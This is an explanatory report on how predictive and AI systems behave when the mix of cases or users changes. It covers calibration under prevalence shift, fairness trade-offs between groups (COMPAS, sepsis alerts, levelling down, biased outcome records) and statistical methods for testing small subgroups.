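The correction is harder for a newer kind of system, the typed decision model, which takes a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. It isn't trained on the user's own task, so there is no old prevalence to remove. In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) give the example of a bank that sends a customer's message to a human whenever the model is less than 90% confident. After a service outage, complaints rise from one message in ten to four in ten, and nobody knows whether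 90% confidence still means the same thing.

One study compared a commercial model called Jev, released in September 2026, with a classifier trained on each task, using five public datasets resampled to simulate new mixes of classes. Moderate shifts did little damage on average. Jev's calibration error grew significantly more than the trained classifier's on only one dataset, financial news, where the difference was 1.7 percentage points. Averaged over 2,000 simulated mixes, the difference was at most one point on any dataset. But individual mixes could do much more damage, and one raised the error rate by 22 points among the hate-speech decisions that passed Jev's confidence threshold.

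In place of the missing prevalence, the researchers started expectation-maximisation from Jev's average prediction on a sample of unlabelled texts. This lowered Jev's calibration error by 2.7 points on financial news and 1.8 points on hate speech, the two tasks on which it was worst calibrated. Starting from the true class frequencies on financial news instead raised the error from 10.7 to 17.2 points. Jev favoured some answers regardless of how common they were, and the method treated that bias as a change in class frequencies.

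Labelled examples helped far more than the label-free correction. On hate speech, that correction alone reduced Jev's error from 27.1 points to 25.4, while recalibrating on labelled examples first reduced it to 7.1. So the shift did not cause most of the error. Iqbal and colleagues also caution that their simulation, like Godau's, changed only how often each class appeared, which makes it an optimistic case for any correction of this kind.

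### When the cases change too

Dutta and colleagues tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model in one US health system with nine hospitals, after training it on local patients. For sepsis within the next eight hours, the AUROC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care. AUROC doesn't depend on prevalence, so differences in how common sepsis was cannot explain the decline. The researchers' explanation is that nearly everyone in intensive care is already very ill, so septic patients stand out less. Wong and colleagues gave a similar reason for the model's weaker results at large referral centres, where more of the sepsis begins in hospital.

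Suppose an alarm multiplies the odds of sepsis by 6 in the emergency department but by only 2 in intensive care, where many patients without sepsis have the same abnormal readings. The prevalence correction still uses 6, so if 20% of intensive care patients have sepsis, it puts a flagged patient's risk at 60% when the true risk is 33%. The operator gets a risk almost twice the true one despite entering the right prevalence.

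There is little direct evidence on sepsis that begins in hospital. *Development and validation of an interpretable model for predicting sepsis mortality* reports a validation AUROC of 0.787 for patients infected outside hospital and 0.729 for those infected in hospital. But that model predicts death in patients who already have sepsis, and the gap was only about 0.01 in its development data.

Researchers can easily attribute to prevalence an effect that has another cause, as a study of opioid use shows. *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility* (Naderalvojoud, Curtin and colleagues, 2025) applied a model built on 41,929 surgical patients at Stanford to 397,150 patients of the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for US military veterans. The model predicts which patients will still be getting opioid prescriptions three to six months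 after surgery. Of the Stanford patients, 14.7% were, compared with 34.3% of the veterans.

The AUROC fell from 0.74 to 0.70, then rose to 0.82 when the researchers retrained the model on veterans. They attribute part of the fall to the higher prevalence, but a change in prevalence alone would not affect the AUROC. Either the patients' records or the link between those records and later opioid use must also have differed. Some of the improvement after retraining may also have come from a much larger training set.

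The prevalence correction would probably have done harm here. It would have multiplied every veteran's odds by three, turning a predicted risk of 60% into 82%, but the model already overestimated risk for patients with high scores. The model also underestimated risks below 60% for veterans who had taken opioids before surgery, so no single multiplier could have fixed both errors.

One of the study's measures improved even though the model got worse. The area under the precision-recall curve, which reflects how many alarms are true at each level of sensitivity, rose from an average of 0.37 across patient groups at Stanford to 0.53 among veterans. Random guessing scores about the same as the prevalence on this measure, and prevalence was higher among veterans, so the model's score fell from roughly two and a half times that of guessing to one and a half times.

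### AI and clinicians across borders

Whether such losses matter depends partly on what the system replaces. *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* (Chen, Li and Lin, 2026) reviewed 171 studies of medical AI in clinical use, covering 209,772 patients, and compared the AI's accuracy with that of human practitioners on the same cases.

| | AI | Human practitioners | Significance |
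|---|---|---|---|
| All studies | 81.7% | 77.8% | P < .001 |
| Same country or city as development | 82.9% | 77.3% | P < .001 |
| Different country or city | 74.1% | 76.3% | P = .45 |

Accuracy depends on the mix of cases, so a harder mix in a new place could lower the AI's score without any fault in the model. But the clinicians faced the same cases, and in the studies that crossed a border or a city boundary, their accuracy was only one point lower, while the AI's was almost nine points lower. These were different studies of different models, so the comparison can't show how much accuracy any particular system loses when it is used somewhere new.

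The P value of .45 in the last row means that the studies couldn't distinguish AI from clinicians in new populations, not that the two are equally good. In lower-middle-income countries, the AI scored 76.7% and the clinicians 82.2%, but this gap was not significant either, because fewer than one patient group in twenty came from such countries. No patient groups came from low-income countries.

Chen, Li and Lin argue that an AI that only matches local clinicians can still be useful where specialists are scarce. They add that overworked clinicians with poor equipment set a low standard, so matching them may not be good enough. The studies appeared between 2000 and 2024 and mostly concern specialised systems, so they provide little evidence about today's chatbots.

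### Planning for a population nobody can predict

Every method so far requires some knowledge of the new population. Developers of a general chatbot often have none, but they can ask how bad the results could get if the mix of users changed. *Evaluating model performance under worst-case subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2021) presents a method for this that takes a minimum size, such as 20% of the test population, and finds the subpopulation of at least that size for which the system performs worst.

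Suppose a chatbot fails 1% of the time for 60% of its users, 2% of the time for another 30%, and 8% of the time for the remaining 10%. Its average failure rate is 2%. The worst-served fifth of users includes everyone in the last group and an equal number from the middle group, so its failure rate is 5%.

| Size of subpopulation | Worst failure rate | Largest growth in any group's share |
|---|---|---|
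| Everyone | 2% | none |
| 50% | 3% | 2 times |
| 20% | 5% | 5 times |
| 10% | 8% | 10 times |

As the last column shows, if no group's share grows more than fivefold and the failure rate in each group stays the same, the chatbot's overall failure rate can't exceed 5%, whatever the new mix. A developer can also start from the highest failure rate it will accept. For a limit of 4%, the smallest subpopulation that meets the limit is 30% of users, so any group's share can grow to a little over three times its old size. The paracetamol chatbot's move from the phone app to the home-care agency raised the share of frail patients thirtyfold, from 3% to 90%.

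In practice nobody knows each user's failure rate, so Li and colleagues train one model to predict the system's errors from the available data about people, such as age and race together. They then average the highest predicted errors in a separate part of the data. This can reveal combinations of traits that a tester would not have thought to check. They tested this method on programs that choose doses of the blood thinner warfarin for 4,788 patients. For the worst-served 5%, every program's error was about six times its average.

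A second experiment tested whether the method helps to choose a system. Four models that classify land use from satellite images were all about 60% accurate on pictures from 2002 to 2013. One had the best average score on a measure that penalises confident mistakes, but another did better for the worst-served subpopulations. On pictures from 2016 to 2018, which the method had never used, the second of these was 56% accurate and the first 51%. Both were much less accurate on pictures from Africa, at 38% and 31% respectively.

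Critics object that the worst case often could never happen. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (2022) makes this argument against a related method in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (2020). In the 2022 paper's example, the method's worst case can be a hospital that gives a laboratory test to every healthy patient and no sick ones. The paper proposes that experts specify which changes are plausible and that developers search only among those. Li and colleagues concede that their approach may be too conservative in some settings.

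The objection is strong when a regulator wants to use the worst case as a pass mark, because almost any system will fail some imaginable population. It is weaker when a developer is choosing between two systems, as the satellite experiment shows. Another weakness of the method is that the worst population for prediction errors may not be the worst for decisions. *Decision-Focused Evaluation of Worst-Case Distribution Shift* (2024) points out that an error does no damage if it leaves the decision unchanged, while a small error can matter a great deal if it changes who gets a scarce resource. Measuring harm instead of error would help, but the method still could not reveal risks to people who are entirely absent from the test data.

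### Users who arrive and users who leave

The mix of users can also change while a system stays deployed in the same place. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of ChatGPT's first 800 million weekly users were highly vulnerable, but 15% of the 400 million it has added since are. The share of vulnerable users would rise from 5% to about 8%, and their number from 40 million to 100 million. An operator who tracked only total users would see 50% growth and miss that the group most likely to suffer harm had grown by 150%.

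The population served may change in a trait that operators don't record. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* simulated a shift towards patients with additional illnesses and found that a medical imaging system performed considerably worse on these patients. It argues that hospitals may not routinely check for such a change, so it could go unnoticed unless software looks for it in the images themselves.

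People who leave are even harder to notice. Suppose a service fails 2% of the time for nine in ten users and 10% of the time for the rest, an average of 2.8%. If half of the badly served users stop using it, the average falls to 2.4%. If all of them do, it falls to 2%. The figure that most developers watch has then fallen by more than a quarter, although the service has improved for nobody. If the developer trains the next version on conversations with the users who stayed, it will have fewer examples of the people it was already failing. Hashimoto and colleagues studied this feedback loop in 2018, and Li and colleagues cite it as a reason poor service to a small group can have lasting consequences.

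Hospital patients rarely choose the software that scores them, so they should be less likely than other users to leave when it serves them badly. With a companion chatbot, badly served users could even become a larger share of those who remain, if the loneliest users are both the worst served and the least willing to stop. A developer can tell these cases apart only by counting how many users leave from each group and asking some of them why.

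## What equal treatment can mean when base rates differ

A developer that reports failure rates separately for each group, a practice called disaggregated evaluation, will nearly always find that the rates differ. Critics may call the gap unfair, while the developer points to another measure on which the groups look the same. Both can have accurate numbers, because researchers have defined "equal treatment" in several precise ways.

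| Criterion | What must be the same in every group |
|---|---|
| Calibration within groups | What a score means: of the people given a 20% risk, 20% turn out to be cases |
| Equal predictive value | The share of alarms that are true |
| Equal false-alarm rates | The chance that a non-case sets off an alarm |
| Equal missed-case rates | The chance that the system overlooks a case |
| Equal thresholds | The score that triggers an alarm |

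Each of these sounds like something a fair system should have. When base rates differ, no imperfect system can have them all.

### The dispute over a Florida risk score

Researchers worked this out while arguing about COMPAS, a program that scores defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of being arrested again. Judges in some places use the scores when deciding on bail. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed scores from Broward County, Florida, counting a score of 5 or more as "high risk". The table combines ProPublica's results with the number of defendants in each group.

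| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants scored | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate of rearrest | 51% | 39% |
| False-alarm rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Missed-case rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Share of "high risk" labels that were right | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica called the COMPAS program biased because Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk label. Its maker replied that the label was about equally reliable for both races. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that when two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect label that is equally reliable for both must differ between them in its false positive rate, its false negative rate, or both.

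The proof counts false alarms in two ways. Their number equals the false-alarm rate times the number of non-cases. It also equals the number of true alarms times (1 − PPV)/PPV, where PPV is the positive predictive value, and the number of true alarms is the sensitivity times the number of cases. Setting the two counts equal and dividing by the number of non-cases gives:

False-alarm rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − missed-case rate)

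If two groups have the same positive predictive value (PPV) and the same missed-case rate but different base rates, their false-alarm rates must differ. With Broward County's base rates, a PPV of 60% and a missed-case rate of 35% for both groups would give a false-alarm rate of 45% for Black defendants and 28% for white defendants.

The gap can be much wider in medicine, where base rates may differ severalfold. At a base rate of 6.4%, the earlier system with 60% sensitivity and a 10% false-alarm rate had a PPV of 29%. To match that sensitivity and PPV in a group with a base rate of 1.8%, it would need a false-alarm rate of 2.7%. To match the PPV and false-alarm rate instead, it would need a sensitivity of 224%, which is impossible.

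When base rates differ, equalising both error rates makes the predictive values (the share of each kind of prediction that proves correct) unequal. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (Berk, Heidari and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a hypothetical 1,000 women and 1,500 men on parole. Half the women and two thirds of the men fail. The algorithm is wrong about 40% of the people who fail and 40% of those who succeed, for both sexes. Among people it predicts will fail, it is wrong about 40% of the women and 25% of the men. Among those it predicts will succeed, it is wrong about 40% of the women and 57% of the men. Retuning the algorithm for men makes predictions of success equally reliable for both sexes, but it then misses 20% of the men who would fail and 40% of the women who would.

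### The general result and its two exceptions

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that a developer cannot escape the problem by reporting risk scores instead of yes-or-no answers. They set three conditions: scores must be calibrated within each group, cases must have the same average score in both groups, and so must non-cases.

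A short calculation shows why the conditions clash. If scores are calibrated, the average score in a group equals its base rate p. Writing x for the average score of cases and y for that of non-cases, this means:

p × x + (1 − p) × y = p, and therefore y = p/(1 − p) × (1 − x)

If a calibrated model gives cases an average score of 30% in both groups, non-cases must average 4.8% in a group with a base rate of 6.4% and 1.3% in a group with a base rate of 1.8%. Healthy members of the first group therefore get higher scores on average than healthy members of the second, only because the condition is more common in their group.

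There are two exceptions. If the system predicts perfectly, cases score 1 and non-cases score 0, and the equation holds for every base rate. If the groups have equal base rates, a developer can meet all three conditions, at worst by giving everybody the same score, which doesn't help tell people apart. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a system can approximately meet the conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The theorem makes no assumption about how the scores are produced, so it also applies to doctors and judges.

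### Unequal results from a system with no mistakes in it

An auditor who finds unequal error rates often suspects too little training data or a careless developer. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) examines what the results would look like for a model with no flaws to fix. It analyses a predictor that gives each person the true probability of the outcome, given everything on record about them.

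In this invented example, 30% of patients with certain warning signs have a disease and 2% of patients without them do. The figures are the same for young and old patients, and the predictor's risk estimates match them exactly. Doctors test everyone whose risk is above 10%.

| | Young patients | Old patients |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with warning signs | 10% | 50% |
| Base rate | 4.8% | 16% |
| Sensitivity | 62.5% | 93.8% |
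| False-alarm rate | 7.4% | 41.7% |
| Share of alarms that are true | 30% | 30% |

The system estimates every patient's risk correctly, though an auditor reading this table might conclude that it misses too many young patients and flags too many old ones. Its errors differ by age because young patients with the disease are less likely to have the signs, and more old patients are borderline.

Closing the gap in sensitivity would do harm here. To raise sensitivity for the young to 93.8%, doctors would have to test five in six of the young patients who have no warning signs, which means 7,500 more tests per 10,000 young patients to find 150 more cases. Lowering sensitivity for the old to 62.5% would take fewer tests, but doctors would have to ignore a third of the old patients with warning signs and would miss 500 more cases per 10,000 old patients.

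Pfohl and colleagues use causal diagrams to work out which gaps to expect between groups. When a person's characteristics cause the outcome, as smoking causes cancer, groups may differ in how common the characteristics are or in how often they lead to the outcome. When the outcome causes the signs, as with a tumour on a scan, groups may differ in how common the disease is or in what it looks like. These differences can occur together.

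The best possible predictor may perform better on average for some groups than for others under any of these arrangements. If it is given each person's group, it will always be calibrated within groups. Its error rates are guaranteed to be equal only if the disease differs between groups in frequency alone and the predictor is not given the group. Adding the group lets the predictor account for the different base rates, which corrects its scores and improves its predictions but makes the error rates unequal. In such a case, a rule that requires equal error rates rewards developers for withholding useful information from the model.

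They advise continuing to publish results by group but adding a second, controlled comparison. The auditor reweights the whole population to resemble the group in whatever might explain the gap, then checks whether the system still does worse for the group. In the example, the warning signs explain the gap. If the auditor gives each young patient with signs a weight of 5 and each one without them a weight of 5/9, half of the weighted young patients have signs, and sensitivity for them rises to exactly 93.8%. If a gap remained, the same signs would mean different things in the two groups, or the model would be processing them differently. A hospital could apply this check to the Boston sepsis results, in which one threshold missed 65% of the cases among patients under 34.

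Which factor to control for depends on why the groups differ. If they differ only in their characteristics, the auditor should match on those. If only the base rate differs and the model ignores group membership, the auditor should match on the outcome. Otherwise, matching on the risk score shows whether a given score means the same in every group. Pfohl and colleagues tried the method on US census data, grouped by race and ethnicity. For predictions of who has public health insurance, giving the model a person's group improved accuracy for nearly every group, and the recorded characteristics generally didn't explain the gaps between groups. Those characteristics explained more of the gaps in predictions of who earns more than $50,000.

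The check can also make a bad model look acceptable. Suppose a developer trained a model on very few patients with kidney disease, and it does poorly on them. A group in which kidney disease is common will get worse results. That gap will vanish when the auditor matches for kidney disease, even though the developer might have been able to close it with more training data. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't always separate errors due to poor fit from those that even the best model would make. So when the mix of patients explains a gap, an auditor still has to ask whether the model could do better for the patients affected.

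### One threshold for everyone

Doctors in the example apply the same 10% threshold to young and old, and some philosophers think this is all that fairness requires. Long (2020) argues in *Fairness in machine learning* that a fair procedure gives proper weight to the interests of each person who might suffer from a wrong decision, and does so by setting the right threshold. When scores are calibrated and base rates differ, equalising the false-alarm rates means using different thresholds for the two groups. A court that does this will detain one person and release another with the same risk because of the group each belongs to.

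In Long's best argument, a hypothetical county instead uses the score to give money to the defendants with the highest risk of rearrest, to help them stay out of trouble. A false alarm then means giving money to someone who didn't need it. Black defendants would still have the higher false-alarm rate, and to equalise the rates the county would have to set a much higher bar for Black defendants to receive the money. Few people who object to the false-alarm rates in the bail case would want that.

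*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) adds that a false-alarm rate can fall for bad reasons. If many more low-risk people enter the pool, the rate's denominator grows, so the rate falls even when the court detains exactly the same people. Making predictions worse for Black defendants can also lower the rate, in which case the people wrongly detained are "simply unlucky" rather than the riskiest.

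Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, think no such example settles the matter for all cases. They treat unfairness as wrongful discrimination, which requires, among other things, that a practice makes members of a socially important group worse off. In their example of a recommendation system, scores that mean different things for different groups leave one group worse off. In another example, a decision-maker uses scores with the same defect but equal error rates, and nobody is worse off. On this view, an auditor has to work out how the errors affect people before choosing a criterion.

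The formula for the best threshold partly supports them, because a single threshold is right for everyone only if each kind of error is equally harmful to everyone. A missed infection that a healthy adult would recover from can kill a transplant patient, so a lower threshold for transplant patients gives equal weight to their interests.

### Whose errors should count most

An operator choosing between systems can compare the harm directly. Suppose a hospital has 9,000 patients under 70, of whom 2% have sepsis, and 1,000 patients over 70, of whom 10% do. The hospital is choosing between three sepsis alert systems that all have a 5% false-alarm rate in both age groups, so they differ only in the cases they miss.

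| | Missed under 70 (of 180 cases) | Missed over 70 (of 100 cases) | All missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 36 (20%) | 40 (40%) | 76 |
| System Y | 72 (40%) | 20 (20%) | 92 |
| System Z | 54 (30%) | 30 (30%) | 84 |

*Lowest total harm* favours X, which misses the fewest cases. Its defenders can say that every patient counts once, and that choosing Y would save 20 more old patients but 36 fewer younger ones. A critic would answer that X finds old patients' sepsis much less often, although they face five times the risk of getting it.

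*The best result for the worst-off group* favours Y. An old patient's chance of having sepsis that the system misses is 4% with X, 3% with Z and 2% with Y, always higher than a younger patient's. This rule accepts a loss of any size to the younger group, as long as the old gain something and remain the worse off.

*Equal error rates* favour Z, the only one of the three that is equally likely to detect sepsis in old and younger patients who have it. Old patients are still five times as likely to have undetected sepsis, because they are five times as likely to have sepsis. By Chouldechova's identity, the difference in base rates also means that 61% of Z's alarms for old patients are true, compared with only 22% for younger ones.

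The rule that protects the worst-off group depends on how the hospital measures who is worst off. If the hospital uses the share of cases missed instead of the risk per patient, the worst figure is 40% for both X and Y, so the rule leads to Z. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) notes that the usual machine-learning version of this rule, which minimises the largest loss for any group, measures harm only by how inaccurate the predictions are. That version would treat a false alarm and a missed case of sepsis as equally bad unless the developer gave them different weights.

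The composition of the population affects only the first rule. If 40% of the hospital's 10,000 patients were over 70, X would miss 184 cases, Z 156 and Y 128, so Y would be best both for the total and for the worst-off group. Y is best on both whenever more than one in six patients are over 70. Below that share, the hospital has to choose between the two aims. Z never has the lowest total, whatever the share.

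None of these counts includes what happens after the alarm. If nurses respond sooner to younger patients, Z will still save a larger share of them, despite its equal error rates. Narayanan (2026), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues more broadly that the statistical properties of algorithms tend to have at best a "nebulous relationship" with what happens to people. Hospitals therefore have good reason to measure deaths and treatment times where they can. But a patient whose sepsis goes unflagged misses the benefit of an alarm whatever the nurses do, so comparing missed cases is still useful.

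### Equality by making some people worse off

A fourth system misses 40% of the cases in both groups. That is 40 old patients, the same number as X, and 72 younger ones, twice as many as X. Judged only by whether error rates are equal, it beats X and ties with Z, even though it misses 36 more patients than X and neither group does better.

Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) argues that the problem is common in practice, because developers often satisfy fairness measures by making the system worse for the better-served groups, or even for all groups. Legal rules can have a similar effect. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) examined a settlement that required Meta to show certain ads more evenly across groups. Meta could meet the targets by showing the ads to fewer people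 overall. In tests with real ads, Meta's method reduced the differences between groups but raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw ads for opportunities.

The standard reply is that equality is one good thing among several. Gustafsson (2020), in *The Levelling-Down Objection and the additive measure of the badness of inequality*, quotes the philosopher Larry Temkin, who thinks a world where only some people are blind is in one respect worse than a world where everyone is. Temkin denies that it would therefore be better to blind everybody, because "Equality is not all that matters." On this view, the fourth system is better than X in one way but worse overall.

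Gustafsson shows that this reply has a problem. Suppose one person has two units of well-being and everyone else has one. If the badness of inequality is the sum of the differences between all pairs of people, it grows with every person added to the population. To hold that it is always wrong to take away the better-off person's extra unit, however large the population and however small the unit, we have to give inequality almost no weight. Measures that average the differences avoid this, but they give up the idea that two people's complaints are worse than one's.

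A more practical answer, from engineers, is to require a minimum standard for every group. *OxonFair* (2024), a software toolkit, lets developers do this. One demonstration required a sensitivity of at least 70% for each group in a collection of skin images. At the sepsis hospital, the same minimum would rule out X, Y and the fourth system, leaving Z. The hospital would also choose Z if it required equal error rates, but with a minimum it could no longer satisfy the rule by serving younger patients worse.

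*What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) points out that rules meant to help the worst-off can still level down if the developer writes them as equalities between groups. If equal shares of each group must be above some threshold, for example, a developer can comply by pushing people below it. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) proposes keeping equality as the aim but adding a baseline for each group that no change may breach. If the baseline is the current system's performance, no group can do worse than it does now. But if the hospital already uses X, that baseline would also forbid Y and Z, because both miss more younger patients than X does. The younger patients would keep their advantage until someone built a better system.

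### When the recorded base rate is wrong

All these comparisons treat the recorded outcomes as true. If one group's illness goes unrecorded more often than another's, that group's base rate will look too low, and a system can meet every criterion on the recorded data and still serve that group's patients badly.

In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues published a study of an algorithm that many US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted each patient's cost and treated high cost as a sign of great need. Sicker people usually cost more, but Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally sick white patients. The algorithm therefore gave them lower scores. According to *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service*, replacing cost as the measure of need would have raised the percentage of Black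 patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

An audit that compared the algorithm's predictions with patients' bills would have found nothing wrong, because, as *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* notes, it predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients. The researchers studied one algorithm at one academic medical centre, and *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that they warned the findings might not apply elsewhere. They later developed a fairer and more accurate version of the algorithm.

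Recorded base rates can differ even when illness rates do not. Suppose 10% of people in each of two groups have a disease, but doctors diagnose every case in the first group and only 60% of cases in the second. The records will show base rates of 10% and 6%. A model calibrated to those records will give equally ill people from the two groups different scores, and a programme that accepts everyone above 8% could accept the person from the first group and reject the person from the second. An operator should correct a model for lower prevalence when prevalence really is lower, but here that correction would build the underdiagnosis into the system.

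The other examples have the same problem. Long notes that COMPAS is meant to predict reoffending but its data record only rearrest, so heavier policing raises a neighbourhood's measured base rate. The four-site study of Epic's sepsis model could not count untreated sepsis, so if clinicians are slower to suspect sepsis in some patients, those patients will seem to have less of it, and the model's misses among them will not be counted.

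Pfohl and colleagues limit their argument to data that represent the population and record outcomes without bias. When records are skewed, neither results by group nor their controlled comparison can reveal the skew without some knowledge of how it arose. Auditors therefore need a second measure of the outcome. A later method for detecting skew, tested on health records, needed data on only 1,024 patients, 3% of those available. It compared three measures of illness (total costs, avoidable costs and number of chronic conditions) and could identify the least biased.

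## Measuring failures in small groups

Comparing a system's failure rates across groups requires enough test cases from each group. Testers normally draw cases at random so that the test set mirrors the population, which leaves too few cases from small groups. A group that makes up 1% of users, for example, supplies only about 100 of 10,000 cases.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose the system handles all 100 of those cases correctly. If its true failure rate for the group is f, the chance of a clean run over n independent cases is (1 − f)^n. The highest failure rate that would still produce a clean run 5% of the time satisfies:

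(1 − f)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − f) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3, and therefore f ≈ 3/n

The last step uses the fact that ln(1 − f) is close to −f when f is small. Statisticians call the result the *rule of three*. With 100 clean cases, the tester can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean cases. If the group is 1% of the population, a random sample would need about 300,000 cases to include that many from the group. A single failure in the group raises the requirement from 3,000 cases to about 4,700.

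A system can also meet the limit and fail the test. If its true failure rate is 0.05%, half the limit, it has a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 cases without a failure.

The cases must also be independent. Three thousand rewordings of one question about infant doses test roughly one situation, so the rule of three would greatly overstate the evidence they provide.

In the earlier example, where 0.5% of exposures accounted for 98% of the expected deaths, a random test of 10,000 cases would include only about 50 from the vulnerable group. The system fails in one in 100 of that group's cases, so the test would have a 60% chance of recording no failures in the group.

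### Dividing a fixed number of test cases

A tester can instead choose how many cases to take from each group. The best division depends on what the tester wants to know. For estimating total harm, the number of cases from each group should be proportional to:

share × severity × √(f × (1 − f))

The square root is the standard deviation of the error, or how much the outcome varies from case to case. The rule follows from the formula for expected harm. If a is this product for a group and n is the number of cases tested in it, the group adds a²/n to the variance of the estimated total, and one more case reduces that by about a²/n². The division is best when an extra case would reduce the variance equally in every group, which happens when n is proportional to a.

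Suppose 99% of users are ordinary and 1% are vulnerable. The system fails ordinary users 1% of the time, causing 1 unit of harm per failure, and fails vulnerable users 4% of the time, causing 20 units per failure. The expected harm is 179 units per 10,000 exposures, including 80 to vulnerable users. The table shows three ways to divide 10,000 test cases, with the standard error (the typical size of the mistake) for each estimate.

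| | Mirrors the population | Best for total harm | Equal groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cases | 9,900 | 7,150 | 5,000 |
| Vulnerable cases | 100 | 2,850 | 5,000 |
| Standard error of total harm (true value 179) | 40 | 14 | 15 |
| Standard error of vulnerable users' failure rate (true value 4%) | 2.0 points | 0.37 points | 0.28 points |

The random sample is the worst for both purposes. Equal samples give the best estimate for vulnerable users and nearly the best for total harm, though the second result depends on how severe the failures are. If every failure did 1 unit of harm, the rule for total harm would assign the vulnerable group only about 195 cases, too few to learn much about it. A tester who wants to protect the worst-served group should therefore start with equal samples, which don't shrink when a group is small or its injuries are mild.

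Under the rule for total harm, the split of test cases also depends on the population served. If vulnerable users rose from 1% to 10% of that population, they should supply about 8,100 of the 10,000 cases. A test designed for the old population would still be valid, but most of its cases would come from the other users.

The rule requires a failure rate before the test has measured one, so testers usually run a small pilot first. If the pilot finds no failures in a group, the estimated standard deviation is zero and the rule assigns that group no cases. A safer choice is to enter the upper limit from the rule of three, which is 3% after 100 cases with no failures. However the cases are divided, the tester has to weight each group's result by its share of the population served before reporting an overall failure rate.

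### Borrowing information from other groups

Some groups are too small to provide thousands of cases. In the Boston sepsis study, the 35% sensitivity for patients under 34 came from only 54 cases, so the true figure could plausibly be from about 24% to 49%.

*Multilevel models* improve such estimates by combining a group's own results with those of other groups. In a simple version, the analyst first calculates each group's failure rate, then estimates how much the true rates vary between groups, after allowing for chance. Each group's estimate then becomes:

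w × own rate + (1 − w) × average rate, where w = variance between groups / (variance between groups + sampling variance)

Suppose the average failure rate is 2% and the true rates of different groups have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. A group with 6 failures in 100 cases has an observed rate of 6%, but the sampling variance of that rate is about twice the variance between groups. The observed rate therefore gets a weight of about a third, the average gets the rest, and the group's estimated rate is 3.4%. A group with 60 failures in 1,000 cases has the same observed rate, but that rate gets a weight of 0.84, so the estimate is 5.3%.

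Across many groups, these estimates are closer to the truth on average than the raw rates. But if the system's true failure rate for a small group is 6%, the estimate will usually be lower, and a developer may overlook the group most in need of attention. Pooling similar groups reduces the problem. For instance, infants' results should be pooled with those of toddlers before those of healthy adults. The raw counts should also appear beside the pooled estimates.

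### Synthetic test cases

Another approach is to generate artificial cases. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (van Breugel, Seedat and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method for this called 3S, short for "synthetic data for subgroup and shift testing". It works mainly on data in tables, such as patient records.

The tester first trains a generative model on the whole real test set, so that it learns how features such as age, illness and outcome occur together. The tester then uses the model to generate many records from the small group, for example older Black patients, and runs the system on them. To gauge the uncertainty, the tester can repeat this with several separately trained models and see how much the results differ.

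The generator learns relationships from everyone in the test set and applies them to the small group, so the method can help even though it adds no new information about that group. In one of the datasets, the oldest group of Black people had only two test cases.

Van Breugel and colleagues tested 3S on five medical and financial datasets and compared its accuracy estimates with results on a much larger set of real cases. For groups defined by two traits at once, such as young women, the average error fell from 20.3 points with the real test cases alone to 11.9 with 3S. 3S also did better for small groups than model-based metrics, an earlier method that models how the system's scores are distributed.

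3S can also simulate a new population. In one experiment, it was used to predict how accurate models trained on US cancer patients would be in the UK, using only a few facts about British patients, such as their ages. As estimates of UK accuracy, the US test results were off by an average of 25.8 points, while the 3S predictions were off by 2.3. The method assumes that the chosen facts account for the difference between the populations, which a tester often can't check beforehand.

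An average error of 11.9 points is far too large to tell whether a failure rate is below 0.1%. Van Breugel and colleagues also warn that the method may fail when a group has only a few real cases. If a dosing test included two infants, the generator might produce infants who resemble small adults, and the dosing system would pass. Separately trained generators could all make the same mistake because they learned from the same test set, so agreement between them is weak evidence that the synthetic cases are realistic.

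### Searching for weak groups nobody has named

All of these methods require someone to name the group first. *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups* (2024) describes AFISP, an algorithm that searches for groups on which a clinical model may do worse. It outputs "interpretable phenotypes", which describe types of patient in terms a doctor can understand. In a model that predicts which patients will deteriorate, AFISP found significant performance gaps between subgroups. The researchers also report that it handles large searches much better than earlier algorithms.

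A search of this kind can start by predicting which patients the model is most likely to fail, as in the method for finding the worst-served fifth of a population. The tester then looks for short rules, such as "over 75 and on dialysis", that separate those patients from everyone else. Finally, the tester measures the model's failure rate in each group these rules define, using only patients left out of the search.

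That last step matters because a search across many groups will find some whose failure rates look high only by chance. Suppose a system fails 4% of the time in each of 20 groups, and the test includes 100 people from each. The highest failure rate measured in any group will be 7% or more about nine times in ten. A developer who skipped the last step might spend months trying to fix a special problem in that group that doesn't exist.

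A search can also miss real problems because it can describe patients only by what their records contain. If a model fails people who speak little English and nobody recorded their language, the search may find no rule or a misleading one.

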